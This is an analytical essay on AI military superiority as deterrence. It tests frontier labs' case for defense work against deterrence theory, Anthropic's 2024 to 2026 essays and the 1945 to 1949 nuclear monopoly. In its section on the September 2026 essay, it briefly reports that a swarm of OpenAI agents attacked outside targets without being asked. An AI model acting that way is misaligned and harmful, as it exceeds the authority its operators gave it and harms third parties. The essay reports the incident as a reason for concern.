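# AI Military Superiority as Deterrence and the Case for Frontier Labs' Participation

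## The deterrence argument and the conditions it must meet

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from attacking by persuading it that an attack would not be worthwhile. Governments practiced it long before anyone had a theory of it. Most of the theory dates from the first decades of the Cold War, when American strategists were trying to work out what would deter the Soviet Union from attacking the United States and Western Europe, so much of it concerns nuclear weapons.

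Since 2024, some leaders of AI companies have used the same idea to explain why their firms should work with the military. Their companies are frontier labs, a group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Frontier labs train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability available at the time. These leaders argue that if American and allied forces have better AI than autocracies such as China and Russia, those governments will expect a war to bring defeat or unacceptable losses, and will not start one. Labs can supply that AI, so they have a reason to take part in defense work.

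The outline contains at least six distinct claims, and some have little to do with AI, such as those about how governments decide on war and how quickly armies change. Deterrence theory helps to separate them.

### Denial, punishment and compellence

A defender can deter an attack in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the attacker expect the attack to fail, for example by placing mines, missiles and troops along a threatened coast. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm that would outweigh the gains even if the attack succeeded. Nuclear retaliation is the standard example. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a journal article on denial strategies, credits the distinction to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. AI could serve either purpose. Software that finds an invasion fleet sooner makes the landing more likely to fail, while a defender could threaten punishment with a cyber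 weapon able to shut down the attacker's power grid.

Some of the classic theorists thought denial was more persuasive than threats of retaliation, according to *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation study of how the United States protects distant allies. An attacker can see the forces in its way but has to guess whether the defender would actually retaliate. AI probably weakens that advantage, because satellite photographs can show an attacker the defender's tanks but not how well its AI model plans an air campaign.

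Deterring an attack is also different from defeating one. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, treated them as two aims that a government must balance. In a passage that Yamashita quotes in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder wrote that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defense reduces its capability to do harm. A country can therefore have one without the other. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on coercion, the economist Thomas Schelling described resistance that has no hope of blocking a conquest but would do the attacker enough harm that the conquest is not worth attempting. Schelling also explained there that the West stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because Western governments thought the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary was not worth the risk, even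 though they did not think it was the stronger side.

For the same reason, *What Deters and Why* concludes that a defender need not show that it can win the local fight, but does need enough force on the spot to prevent a fait accompli, a quick seizure completed before help arrives. Gerson, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, likewise considers preventing a fait accompli central to modern conventional deterrence.

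Military superiority also does not guarantee deterrence, because a state may attack even when it thinks it would probably lose. In *Conventional Deterrence*, an interview about his book of the same name, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (2018) gives two examples: Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 and Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973. He says both states rated their military chances as poor but had political reasons that made the risk seem worth taking.

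Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which keeps an opponent from starting something, from what he called compellence, which makes it do something, such as withdraw. He illustrated the difference with two cars. If I park across your path, the decision to collide is yours, and I can wait forever. If I want you to move, I have to drive at you, fast enough that only you can prevent the crash, and I have to set a deadline. Compellence is usually harder because the side making the threat has to act first, and because a demand to "go back" doesn't specify how far. The lab leaders' argument, in the form considered here, needs only deterrence, so a case in which superior weapons failed to force a concession from a rival is weak evidence against it, and a successful case is not quite evidence for it.

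### When a rival attacks

A simple rule puts these ideas together. A rival attacks if

p·B − C > S

where p is its chance of winning, B the value of the prize, C the cost of the war and S the value of not attacking. Schaub (2009) describes deterrence in much the same terms: a threat works when it brings the expected value of defiance below the expected value of compliance. Denial does this mainly by lowering p, and punishment by raising C.

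Suppose a rival values a prize at 100 and peace at 10, and would lose 30 by fighting, whether or not it won. With an even chance of winning (p = 0.5), war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 to the rival, which is more than peace, so it attacks. If the defender fields AI that cuts the rival's chance to 0.35, war is worth only 35 − 30 = 5, and the rival does better by keeping the peace.

In this example, the rival is indifferent between war and peace at p = 0.4, where both are worth 10. A technology that cut the rival's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.45 would not change its decision to attack, even if the technology helped the defender once fighting began. A cut from 0.35 to 0.2 would not change the rival's decision either, because it would already have chosen peace. AI can therefore improve an army considerably without deterring anyone who would otherwise have attacked.

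With p still at 0.5, the defender could also threaten enough punishment to push C above 40, or make peace worth more than 20 to the rival, for example through trade or by settling a grievance. *What Deters and Why* gives a lot of weight to making peace more attractive, because leaders compare war with their alternatives and seldom judge it on its own merits. It argues that Soviet leaders invaded Afghanistan in 1979 because they feared losing a client state more than they feared the invasion's costs.

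Every number in the rule is the rival's own estimate. A rival that does not know its chance of winning has fallen from 0.5 to 0.35 still attacks, because it expects a gain of 20. The war is really worth 5 to it, less than the 10 it could have had by doing nothing. The defender's AI has lowered the rival's chance of winning but has not deterred the attack. A rival that overrates the defender's AI, on the other hand, may hold back from a war it would have won.

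An attacker is also harder to deter when it values the prize more. If the prize is worth 130 instead of 100, a 0.35 chance of success is again enough for war (45.5 − 30 = 15.5). Mearsheimer expects deterrence over Taiwan to be difficult for roughly this reason, since China is deeply committed to ending the island's independence and would search for ways to do it.

The rule includes the defender's will to act only as part of C. A formula by the political scientist Alexander George, which Yamashita reproduces, makes it explicit. Deterrence is likely to hold when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p now stands for the probability that the defender retaliates, C for the attacker's cost and R for the damage it expects to suffer. If C and R together come to three times the value of the prize, the rival must put the probability of retaliation above one in four for the threat to work, and if they only equal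 the prize, above one in two. AI might increase the damage a defender can threaten, but it is harder to see how it would make a government more willing to retaliate.

Real decisions are more complicated than either formula. *What Deters and Why* reviews case studies that rarely show a single moment when leaders chose war. Leaders usually became convinced over months or years that they had to fight. The formulas are best used to check which quantity a given claim about AI is supposed to change.

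### Threats that bring on an attack

The threat "one more step and I shoot" deters only if it comes with a promise not to shoot if the other side stops. Schelling thought Western strategists tended to forget the promise. An enemy that expects to be attacked whatever it does has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner.

A preemptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes its enemy is about to strike. In a preventive war, a state strikes because it expects the balance of power to worsen for it over the longer term. Both often arise from a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another less secure and provoke a response. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, reduces the pressure to attack first because a state that has it can wait out a crisis without losing the power to hit back.

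There is an old dispute over how much superiority matters between states that both have this capability. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), the Air & Space Forces Association's printing of an essay by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, opens with the theory, then gaining support, that if America could devastate the Soviet Union with 500 hydrogen bombs, it hardly mattered whether the Soviets could reply with 5,000. The editors suspected that the theory was popular because it would save money. If the theory is right, military AI adds little to nuclear deterrence unless it threatens the other side's retaliatory force, and an AI able to do that would give the other side a strong reason to act first.

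It is also unclear how well deterrence works below the nuclear level. Mutual second-strike capability can make smaller wars seem safer to start, which theorists call the stability-instability paradox. Mearsheimer said in 2018 that he did not know whether cyberattacks on military networks would weaken deterrence, because the side that struck first could win by paralyzing the other, or strengthen it, because the victim could still respond in kind.

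An AI lead seems most useful for deterring an opportunist, a government that would attack if it saw an easy win. But *What Deters and Why* holds that deterrence fails about as often through an attacker's paranoia and desperation as through opportunism. A growing lead could make a frightened government more likely to attack.

### The six conditions

The argument for lab participation can now be set out as a chain.

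1. Effect: AI changes the expected outcome of a war, by lowering the attacker's chance of winning or raising its costs. Otherwise the rival has nothing new to take into account.
2. Belief: the rival's leaders believe it. If they do not, they act on the old numbers, and the AI may help to win a war that it did nothing to prevent.
3. Restraint: the rival does better by waiting than by striking. Where waiting looks worse, the lead becomes a motive for the attack it was meant to stop.
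4. Duration: the lead lasts. A rival that expects to catch up in a few months can simply put off its plans.
5. Absorption: armed forces can use the AI. A country whose best models never reach its forces has a lead in laboratories and none in the field.
6. Need: deterrence depends on what frontier labs in particular can supply. If defense contractors could do as well with models that anyone can download, deterrence might hold perfectly well, but it would give the labs no reason to take part.

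If any of the first five conditions fails, deterrence itself suffers. If only the sixth fails, deterrence is unaffected, but the conclusion about labs no longer follows. If all six hold, a lab has one reason to do defense work, which it may still weigh against reasons to stay out.

Some of the conditions conflict. A defender makes its rival believe in a weapon by showing it, but showing it may help the rival copy it, which shortens the lead. The larger the weapon's effect, the more a rival stands to lose by waiting while it enters service. The conditions must therefore hold together, for the same technology and against the same rival, and good evidence for each one from a different case does not show that they do.

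In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) address most of the six conditions. They call for closer partnerships between the national security establishment and AI companies, which is the need condition. They report that the government could make little use of the most powerful models for important defense work because it lacked computing infrastructure and quick procurement, so the absorption condition was not met. They think that a lead of several months in capability could bring a massive strategic advantage, but warn that it could also destabilize relations and lead to strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure, which puts restraint in doubt. They were cautious about effect, writing that as of November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough with the potential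 to undermine American military superiority. They also observe that open models were not far behind the companies' own, which weakens the case for both duration and need. It is therefore possible to support the partnerships without thinking that all six conditions are met.

Mearsheimer doubts the first condition. Asked in 2018 about autonomous weapons and AI, he said he did not see them making conventional deterrence more or less likely to work. That one-sentence answer predates today's frontier models and is weak evidence on its own, but the reasoning behind it is stronger. He accepts that new weapons alter military calculations, but argues that what counts is how armies use them. *What Deters and Why* summarizes his 1983 book as arguing that deterrence tends to fail when an attacker sees a way to a rapid victory and to hold when it faces a long war of attrition. On this view, the effect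 of any military AI on deterrence depends on whether it makes a rapid victory harder or easier for the attacker.

### Inferring deterrence from peace

Deterrence leaves little evidence when it works. If a rival does not attack, the threat may have stopped it, but the rival may never have intended to attack, or may have held back for other reasons the defender never learned. *What Deters and Why* adds that governments usually try a dozen or more measures together, and that even the leaders those measures were meant to deter may be unable to say which ones mattered.

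The difficulty is greatest for what theorists call general deterrence, which aims to discourage attack over many years. Immediate deterrence aims to stop a particular attack in a particular crisis, so historians can at least examine that crisis. With general deterrence, there may be no crisis to examine and therefore no decision to find.

A few years of peace are weak evidence that a deterrent works. Suppose that, with no AI deterrent, the chance of war with a given rival were 5 percent a year. Five years of peace would still follow about 77 percent of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself five times). A perfect deterrent would raise that to 100 percent, so five peaceful years favor a perfect deterrent over a useless one by odds of only about 1.3 to 1. Twenty years of peace would raise the odds to nearly 3 to 1, but no frontier model has existed that long. A war would be much stronger evidence,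 this time that deterrence had failed. The historical record is therefore slanted toward failures of deterrence, which are documented, because most of the successes, if they happened, are invisible.

Historians can still answer narrower questions, such as whether a weapon worked in battle, how soon the other side had its own, and how long an army took to learn to use it. Where archives are open, they can sometimes see whether a rival's leaders discussed the weapon when they considered war. Such evidence can show that one of the conditions for deterrence was not met, or make it more plausible that one was, even where nobody can establish that deterrence prevented a war.

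## Anthropic's case for a democratic military lead, 2024 to 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a democratic military lead in four essays between October 2024 and September 2026, and the company added a policy paper in May 2026. Amodei wants the lead for deterrence, but at different points he also wants it so that democracies can contain autocracies, outcompete them, and have time to build AI safely.

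### From the entente to the pacing plan

*Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good AI could do, for example in medicine. In a short section on politics, Amodei proposes an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale it up quickly and keep advanced chips away from adversaries. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay, quotes his proposal that the coalition use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and share AI's benefits with countries that support its strategy for promoting democracy (the carrot). Amodei likens the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Countries that held out would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the competition than facing a stronger enemy.

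The coalition wants to deter a holdout from attacking, but it also wants the holdout to stop competing. The second aim is closer to what Schelling called compellence, which is harder to achieve than deterrence. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the whole plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, chiefly because nobody knew how to control the systems that the entente would be racing to build.

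The early texts are vague about how AI becomes military power. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei about this in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. He answered with an image he has used ever since, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" whose inhabitants could control swarms of drones and analyze intelligence. Its population was 10 million in that interview, 50 million in a January 2026 essay and 100 million in a June 2026 essay, so the figure is best read as an illustration.

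*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, connects the national strategy to Anthropic's own business. He fears that if one state's military controlled the country of geniuses and other states had nothing comparable, a war between them would be like a war between humans and mice. He argues that the countermeasures some people expect, such as drones to fight drones and better defenses against cyberattack, could come only from comparably powerful AI. Democracies therefore need such AI to defend themselves, and he writes that this is why Anthropic considers it important to provide AI to intelligence and defense agencies in the United States and allied democracies. He gives high priority to democracies already under attack, naming Ukraine and, because of cyberattacks, Taiwan.

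That argument supports matching the autocracies. Amodei goes further and says that democracies must "match and outclass them militarily". His case for outclassing them depends on a separate claim that each generation of AI helps build the next, so whoever is ahead may pull further ahead. If that is right, parity would not last, and a democracy that aimed for it might fall behind for good. Parity may be enough for defense if the claim is wrong, and outclassing the autocracies would then need another justification.

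In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of China's and argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they acted at once. The paper describes two scenarios for the year 2028. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China does not match a new American capability until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has put them to use faster. The first scenario contains the most direct statement of the deterrence argument in any of these texts, that America's overwhelming advantage is "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Anthropic doesn't say what aggression it means, or whether the advantage would deter by denial or by punishment.

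A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* developed the entente into a fuller plan. Members of a coalition of democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend one another by producing enough AI-powered drones and cyberdefenses, building computing facilities for classified work, and sharing intelligence. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The coalition would admit new members that met its standards, including rejecting AI-powered repression, and would ideally grow to include the whole world. If some regimes stayed out, democracies would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" them.

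By September 2026, Amodei was more worried about the speed of AI progress. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to. He proposes three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators employee-like access, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The lead now also matters because it would give democracies room to slow down.

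### Deterrence, containment and predominance

A state can pursue all these aims at once, but they place different demands on a rival. Deterrence aims only to prevent particular acts, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Containment aims to limit China's power and influence even if it attacks nobody. Predominance means being strong enough to set the terms for other states. In its extreme form, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, one state has a large enough lead to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers.

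In January 2026 Amodei moved from the first of these to the third within a paragraph. He wrote that a coalition with predominance in powerful AI could defend itself and also contain autocracies and limit their "AI totalitarian abuses". He wanted democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raised, without fully endorsing, the view that people cannot accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists.

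The worked example from the previous section shows how these aims can conflict. There, AI cut the rival's chance of winning to 0.35, so that war was worth 5 to it and peace 10. Now suppose the defender also cuts off the rival's chips, isolates it diplomatically and works to weaken its government, so that peace is worth 0. War, still worth 5, is again the rival's better choice. Containment has therefore raised the military superiority needed for deterrence, and the defender's AI would have to bring the rival's chance of winning below 0.3 to restore it.

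Schelling thought every deterrent threat needs a promise not to punish the other side if it complies, and that promise also becomes less credible. A government has less reason to keep the peace if it expects its enemies to use their lead to undermine it either way.

The aims are still compatible. The United States spent four decades both containing and deterring the Soviet Union, and the Cold War ended without a war between them. The shared benefits that *Machines of Loving Grace* offers would also raise the value of peace. But in return an autocracy would have to accept a strategy for promoting democracy, or in the June version give up AI-powered repression, and its leaders may well think that worse than going without the benefits.

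Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that deterrence could succeed perfectly and still leave a world split into autocratic spheres, each repressing its own people with tools that make revolt almost impossible. This is his answer to the charge that he wants too much, and it is a serious reason to want more than deterrence. But a rival's leaders would find that reason threatening, and it means that much of the case for a lead would hold even if superiority deterred nobody.

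### Bauschard's questions

The day after the September essay appeared, Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asked in *The Race to What?* (2026) what exactly the United States was supposed to lead in. He agrees that democracies need enough military and technological strength to deter aggression. He objects to one passage, in which Amodei writes that a lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies" and gives AI-driven drones as the example. Borrowing a term from competitive debate, he calls this "an incomplete link chain".

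He wants to know what the lead is in, how large it is, how long it will last, and how it turns into military power. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has more AI in its factories and vehicles. An American company might release the best model in September, and a Chinese model might beat it in October. A higher benchmark score doesn't supply the minerals, factories, trained engineers and specially organized units that drones require. In his view, a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could use a cyber weapon that America could neither detect nor recover from.

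Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It ranks intelligence first because it expects the abilities of frontier models to cause the largest geopolitical changes. The lead it describes is 12 to 24 months. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik relaying the Chinese paper *Global Times*, quotes Amodei as hoping to widen the lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period when he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically. In a footnote to the January essay, he doubted that chip controls could hold autocracies back for more than a few years, since they would eventually make their own chips.

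Anthropic's answer to the last question, how an AI lead becomes military power, is the least complete. Its best example is cyber. If a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, the Chinese government would have had first use of a system that finds software vulnerabilities and links them into attacks. This example meets Bauschard's standard better than drones do, because a cyber weapon needs no factory. Frontier models could also add to military power by speeding up research on semiconductors and materials, and eventually on weapons. That is plausible, but the pace would still depend largely on factories and test ranges. The comparison of Marines and swordsmen is an analogy, and Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at three years.

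The difference between the laboratory and the field matters enough to put in symbols. Call the time by which one country's best models are ahead of another's its model lead, and the time by which its forces can use a given AI capability before the other side's forces can its fielded lead. Then

fielded lead = model lead + rival's fielding time − own fielding time.

If American models are 18 months ahead, the middle of Anthropic's range, and both armed forces need a year to put a new capability to use, the fielded lead is also 18 months. That lead falls to zero if American forces need 30 months and Chinese forces need 12. Anthropic writes that a regime in control of a new military capability could field it "in weeks, not years". If China needed one month, American forces would have to field the same capability in less than 19 months to keep any lead.

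Anthropic's second scenario describes this outcome, with China deploying slightly worse models faster and the balance of power shifting in its favor. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* attributes much the same plan to Beijing, which would accept a lag of one or two years in models and win by building them into drones, robots and missile targeting while the better American models are used to answer questions in data centers. Anthropic therefore accepts part of Bauschard's objection, but it has not explained why it expects a lead of 12 to 24 months to survive the delay in fielding.

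Bauschard also warns that Chinese leaders might see an overwhelming American advantage as a sign that their time to act is running out.

### From a national lead to a military contract

The claim that democracies should lead in AI is different from the claim that AI labs should supply armed forces. The United States could be 18 months ahead even if all its labs refused military work, because the lead comes from chips, researchers and money. Anthropic's paper ends with three recommendations: close the loopholes in chip controls, stop Chinese labs from distilling American models, and promote exports of American AI. (Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy much of its ability cheaply.) None of them involves a lab supplying an armed force. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most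 significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

Other companies take the same step with less argument, or with a different one.

OpenAI argued in *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security*, published in October 2024, that democracies should keep the lead in AI and that, with the right safeguards, AI could help deter adversaries and prevent conflict. It did not explain how AI would do this. In December 2024 the company announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones. Its later lobbying focused on protecting the lead in AI. In February 2026 it sent a House committee a memo titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", which, according to Mahmood's written testimony, accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of stealing American capabilities through distillation.

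In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In the accompanying post, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika pointed to a global competition for AI leadership. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They argued for cooperation in general, which could as easily mean cyberdefense or logistics as weapons, and made no claim about deterrence.

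The most direct claim about deterrence comes from Alex Karp, whose company, Palantir, builds software that combines an organization's data and runs AI models on it. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and that one built on AI is about to begin. They also argue that Silicon Valley's engineers have an obligation to help defend the country, which would apply even to AI that made soldiers safer without deterring anyone. Chhabra similarly testified that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first.

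Palantir integrates other companies' models and does not train frontier ones, so Karp's argument provides little evidence about the need condition. An integrator could in principle build its products on a model from any willing lab or on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published for anyone with the hardware to run.

These companies also have a commercial interest in the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology firms have invoked competition with China since 2018 to argue against regulation and for military partnerships. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on the "open secret" that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done in Washington. This interest doesn't refute the argument, which some of its proponents plainly believe, but it is a reason to ask them for the missing steps.

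The fielding equation is probably the best way to supply them. A model lead deters nobody until soldiers can use the models, and a lab's engineers can help them do so sooner by adapting a model to classified networks and teaching people how it fails. If their help cut American fielding time from 30 months to 15, it would add 15 months to the fielded lead, more than most export controls would add. This is a good argument for having some frontier lab do the work.

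The argument is weaker for any single lab. If the leading lab refused and the next-best willing lab was three months behind, the refusal would set the armed forces back about three months, assuming the second lab's engineers were equally helpful. The setback would be large only if most labs refused together, or if one had something the others could not supply. A lab might still prefer to take part because a supplier can ask for limits on how the armed forces use its models, as Anthropic did.

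Amodei also sees risks in supplying armed forces. In January he ranked democracies competitive in AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those who might misuse AI to seize power. An army of drones needs few people to run it, so it removes a traditional check on tyranny, the soldier who refuses an order. His rule is that democracies may use AI to defend themselves in any way that does not make them resemble the autocracies they oppose. In June he also proposed an accountable "off switch" for autonomous weapons and a ban on using them at home.

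A critic in *Current Affairs* objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The critic writes that the United States had itself just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. Whether or not that description is fair, it bears on deterrence, which requires a rival to believe that it will be safe if it keeps the peace. A rival will believe this only if the stronger side has a record of leaving peaceful rivals alone.

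### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if labs used the time to improve their control of AI systems. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead.

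These two statements are hard to satisfy together. With a lead of about six months, a one-year delay would put China six months ahead if it did not slow down too. Even the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants by 2028 is no longer than the delay Amodei would like. Any part of the lead that labs use for safety work can also no longer help deter an attack. Amodei wrote in January of a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI carefully while still beating the autocracies comfortably, which assumes the lead is longer than the delay.

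His solution is to widen the lead while using it. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asks governments in the September essay not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling and to prevent unauthorized distillation, so that the lead stays "as large as possible". This is difficult, according to the same article, because China can respond by restricting the rare earths used in precision-guided missiles and drones. A policy meant to preserve military superiority in AI could leave the United States short of materials for its other weapons.

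A slowdown may shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay, because Chinese labs get part of their speed from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They distill American models, copy methods that American labs have already shown to work, and gain access to American chips. The article puts China six or seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If a slowdown removed all of this help at once, the United States could delay by about a year and still be slightly ahead, but Chinese labs could keep learning from American ones until they had nearly caught up. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated AI research would reduce the lead substantially but probably not eliminate it.

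Delaying public release seems to sacrifice less of the American lead. If following American releases saves Chinese labs six months, and American labs hold each model back for six months longer, Chinese labs lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the real gap may hardly change. Armed forces could still receive the models early, so the lead in deployed military AI need not shrink. But ChinaTalk points out that delaying release is not really pacing, because capabilities inside the labs would grow as fast as before. A delay would do little about Amodei's first worry, that AI is accelerating its own development.

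The remaining option is for China to slow down too. In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute published four days after Amodei's essay, Hal Brands argues that if the United States is considering pacing, it must make a serious effort to ensure that China also holds back. If both sides slowed equally, the American lead would stay the same. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, had argued in July that such an agreement would favor China. In its view, American companies would obey the rules because courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not, much as Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles. Because China is behind, it would benefit from slowing everyone else while speeding up itself.

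Verification might answer that objection, but Amodei accepts that it would be difficult. In January he had gone further, writing that he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the state newspaper *China Daily* responded to the September essay by describing its plan as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance", though the newspaper also called for cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone. Beijing has an obvious reason for suspicion, because the proposal for joint restraint comes with a program to widen the American lead. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

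Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the lead may never feel large enough. She asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She explains that evidence of an American lead in models doesn't reassure people who worry about China's electricity, talent or factories, so "get ahead first" can justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely. The lead needed for deterrence is also unspecified. It would have to convince Chinese leaders that an attack on Taiwan would fail or do China too much harm, and neither Amodei nor Anthropic has said how many months ahead in AI that would take.

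## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. No other state in modern times has been the only one with so decisive a weapon, and the monopoly lasted at least twice as long as the AI lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028. This case is a good test of effect, belief, restraint and duration. It is also relevant to absorption, since American forces found the bomb hard to use. It can't test need, because the government owned the bombs itself.

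### A small and secret stockpile

The United States had very few bombs for most of this period. The official count comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a collection of historical statistics, gives higher numbers, but both series rise fastest after 1947. The Soviet figures, which are less reliable, are estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of the Indian disarmament group CNDP.

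| Year | American weapons, official count | Total yield in megatons, official | American weapons, Gartner | Soviet weapons, CNDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 | – |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 | – |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 | – |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 | 5 |

The bombs were also hard to deliver, and three years after Hiroshima American forces barely met the absorption condition. From 1946 until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry an atomic bomb, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on how Moscow dealt with the monopoly. All belonged to a unit in New Mexico and would have needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In mid-1948 all the assembly teams together could prepare two a day, so readying the 50 in the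 official count would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the nuclear bomber force late that year, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit the target. Half of the 303 runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, too far for a bomb of the Hiroshima type to be effective.

Few Americans knew this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control. "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" he asked, and complained that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer.

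Stalin may have been better informed than the senator. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* quotes the historian Vojtech Mastny's conclusion that Soviet intelligence had accurate information about American strength, including the number of bombs. Soviet leaders were frightened anyway. The diplomat Andrei Gromyko recalled that the General Staff worried about what even 10 or 15 bombs could do to Soviet cities, and in 1950 Stalin feared that a few could destroy Moscow. In public he said that atomic bombs were meant to scare people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. He said this to discourage American blackmail, so a rival's public dismissal of a weapon is poor evidence of what its leaders believe.

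### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and waterways to West Berlin, which had two million people and lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone. The Western powers had just agreed to create a West German state and were introducing a new currency for it. Stalin could have waited, because the Soviet Union was getting close to having its own bomb. But the historians Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov conclude that he thought losing western Germany would be worse than risking a confrontation with the only country that had the bomb. In terms of the earlier rule, S, the value of not acting, had fallen.

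Stalin was careful after challenging the United States. His forces did not seriously interfere with the Berlin airlift. They could have jammed its radars without firing a shot, but Soviet officials kept helping to manage the air traffic. The blockade on the ground was only partial. American intelligence reported in October 1948 that trade with the East still met most of the needs of the Western sectors. In May 1949 Stalin gave up the blockade in exchange for a conference, and the founding of the West German state went ahead.

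Schelling's example of the parked car helps explain the outcome. Like the car, the Soviet blockade left the Americans to decide whether to force their way through. The airlift bypassed the blockade, which left Moscow to decide whether to start a collision. Fear of American bombs may be one reason Stalin didn't. The UK Government's *Coal, Calories and Candy Bombers* (2018) points out that the wartime allies had also agreed on the air corridors, and that the Soviets never seriously challenged that agreement.

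In July the American government tried to add a nuclear signal by announcing that it would send 60 B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* calls this the most overt use of the bomb to support foreign policy in those years, but the aircraft had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. Soviet leaders probably knew this, and their behavior did not change. Their lack of response doesn't show that they doubted the American threat, because the belief condition was largely met without the signal. They already expected the United States to use nuclear weapons in a war, and they had approved new air defenses, especially for Moscow, before the bombers arrived.

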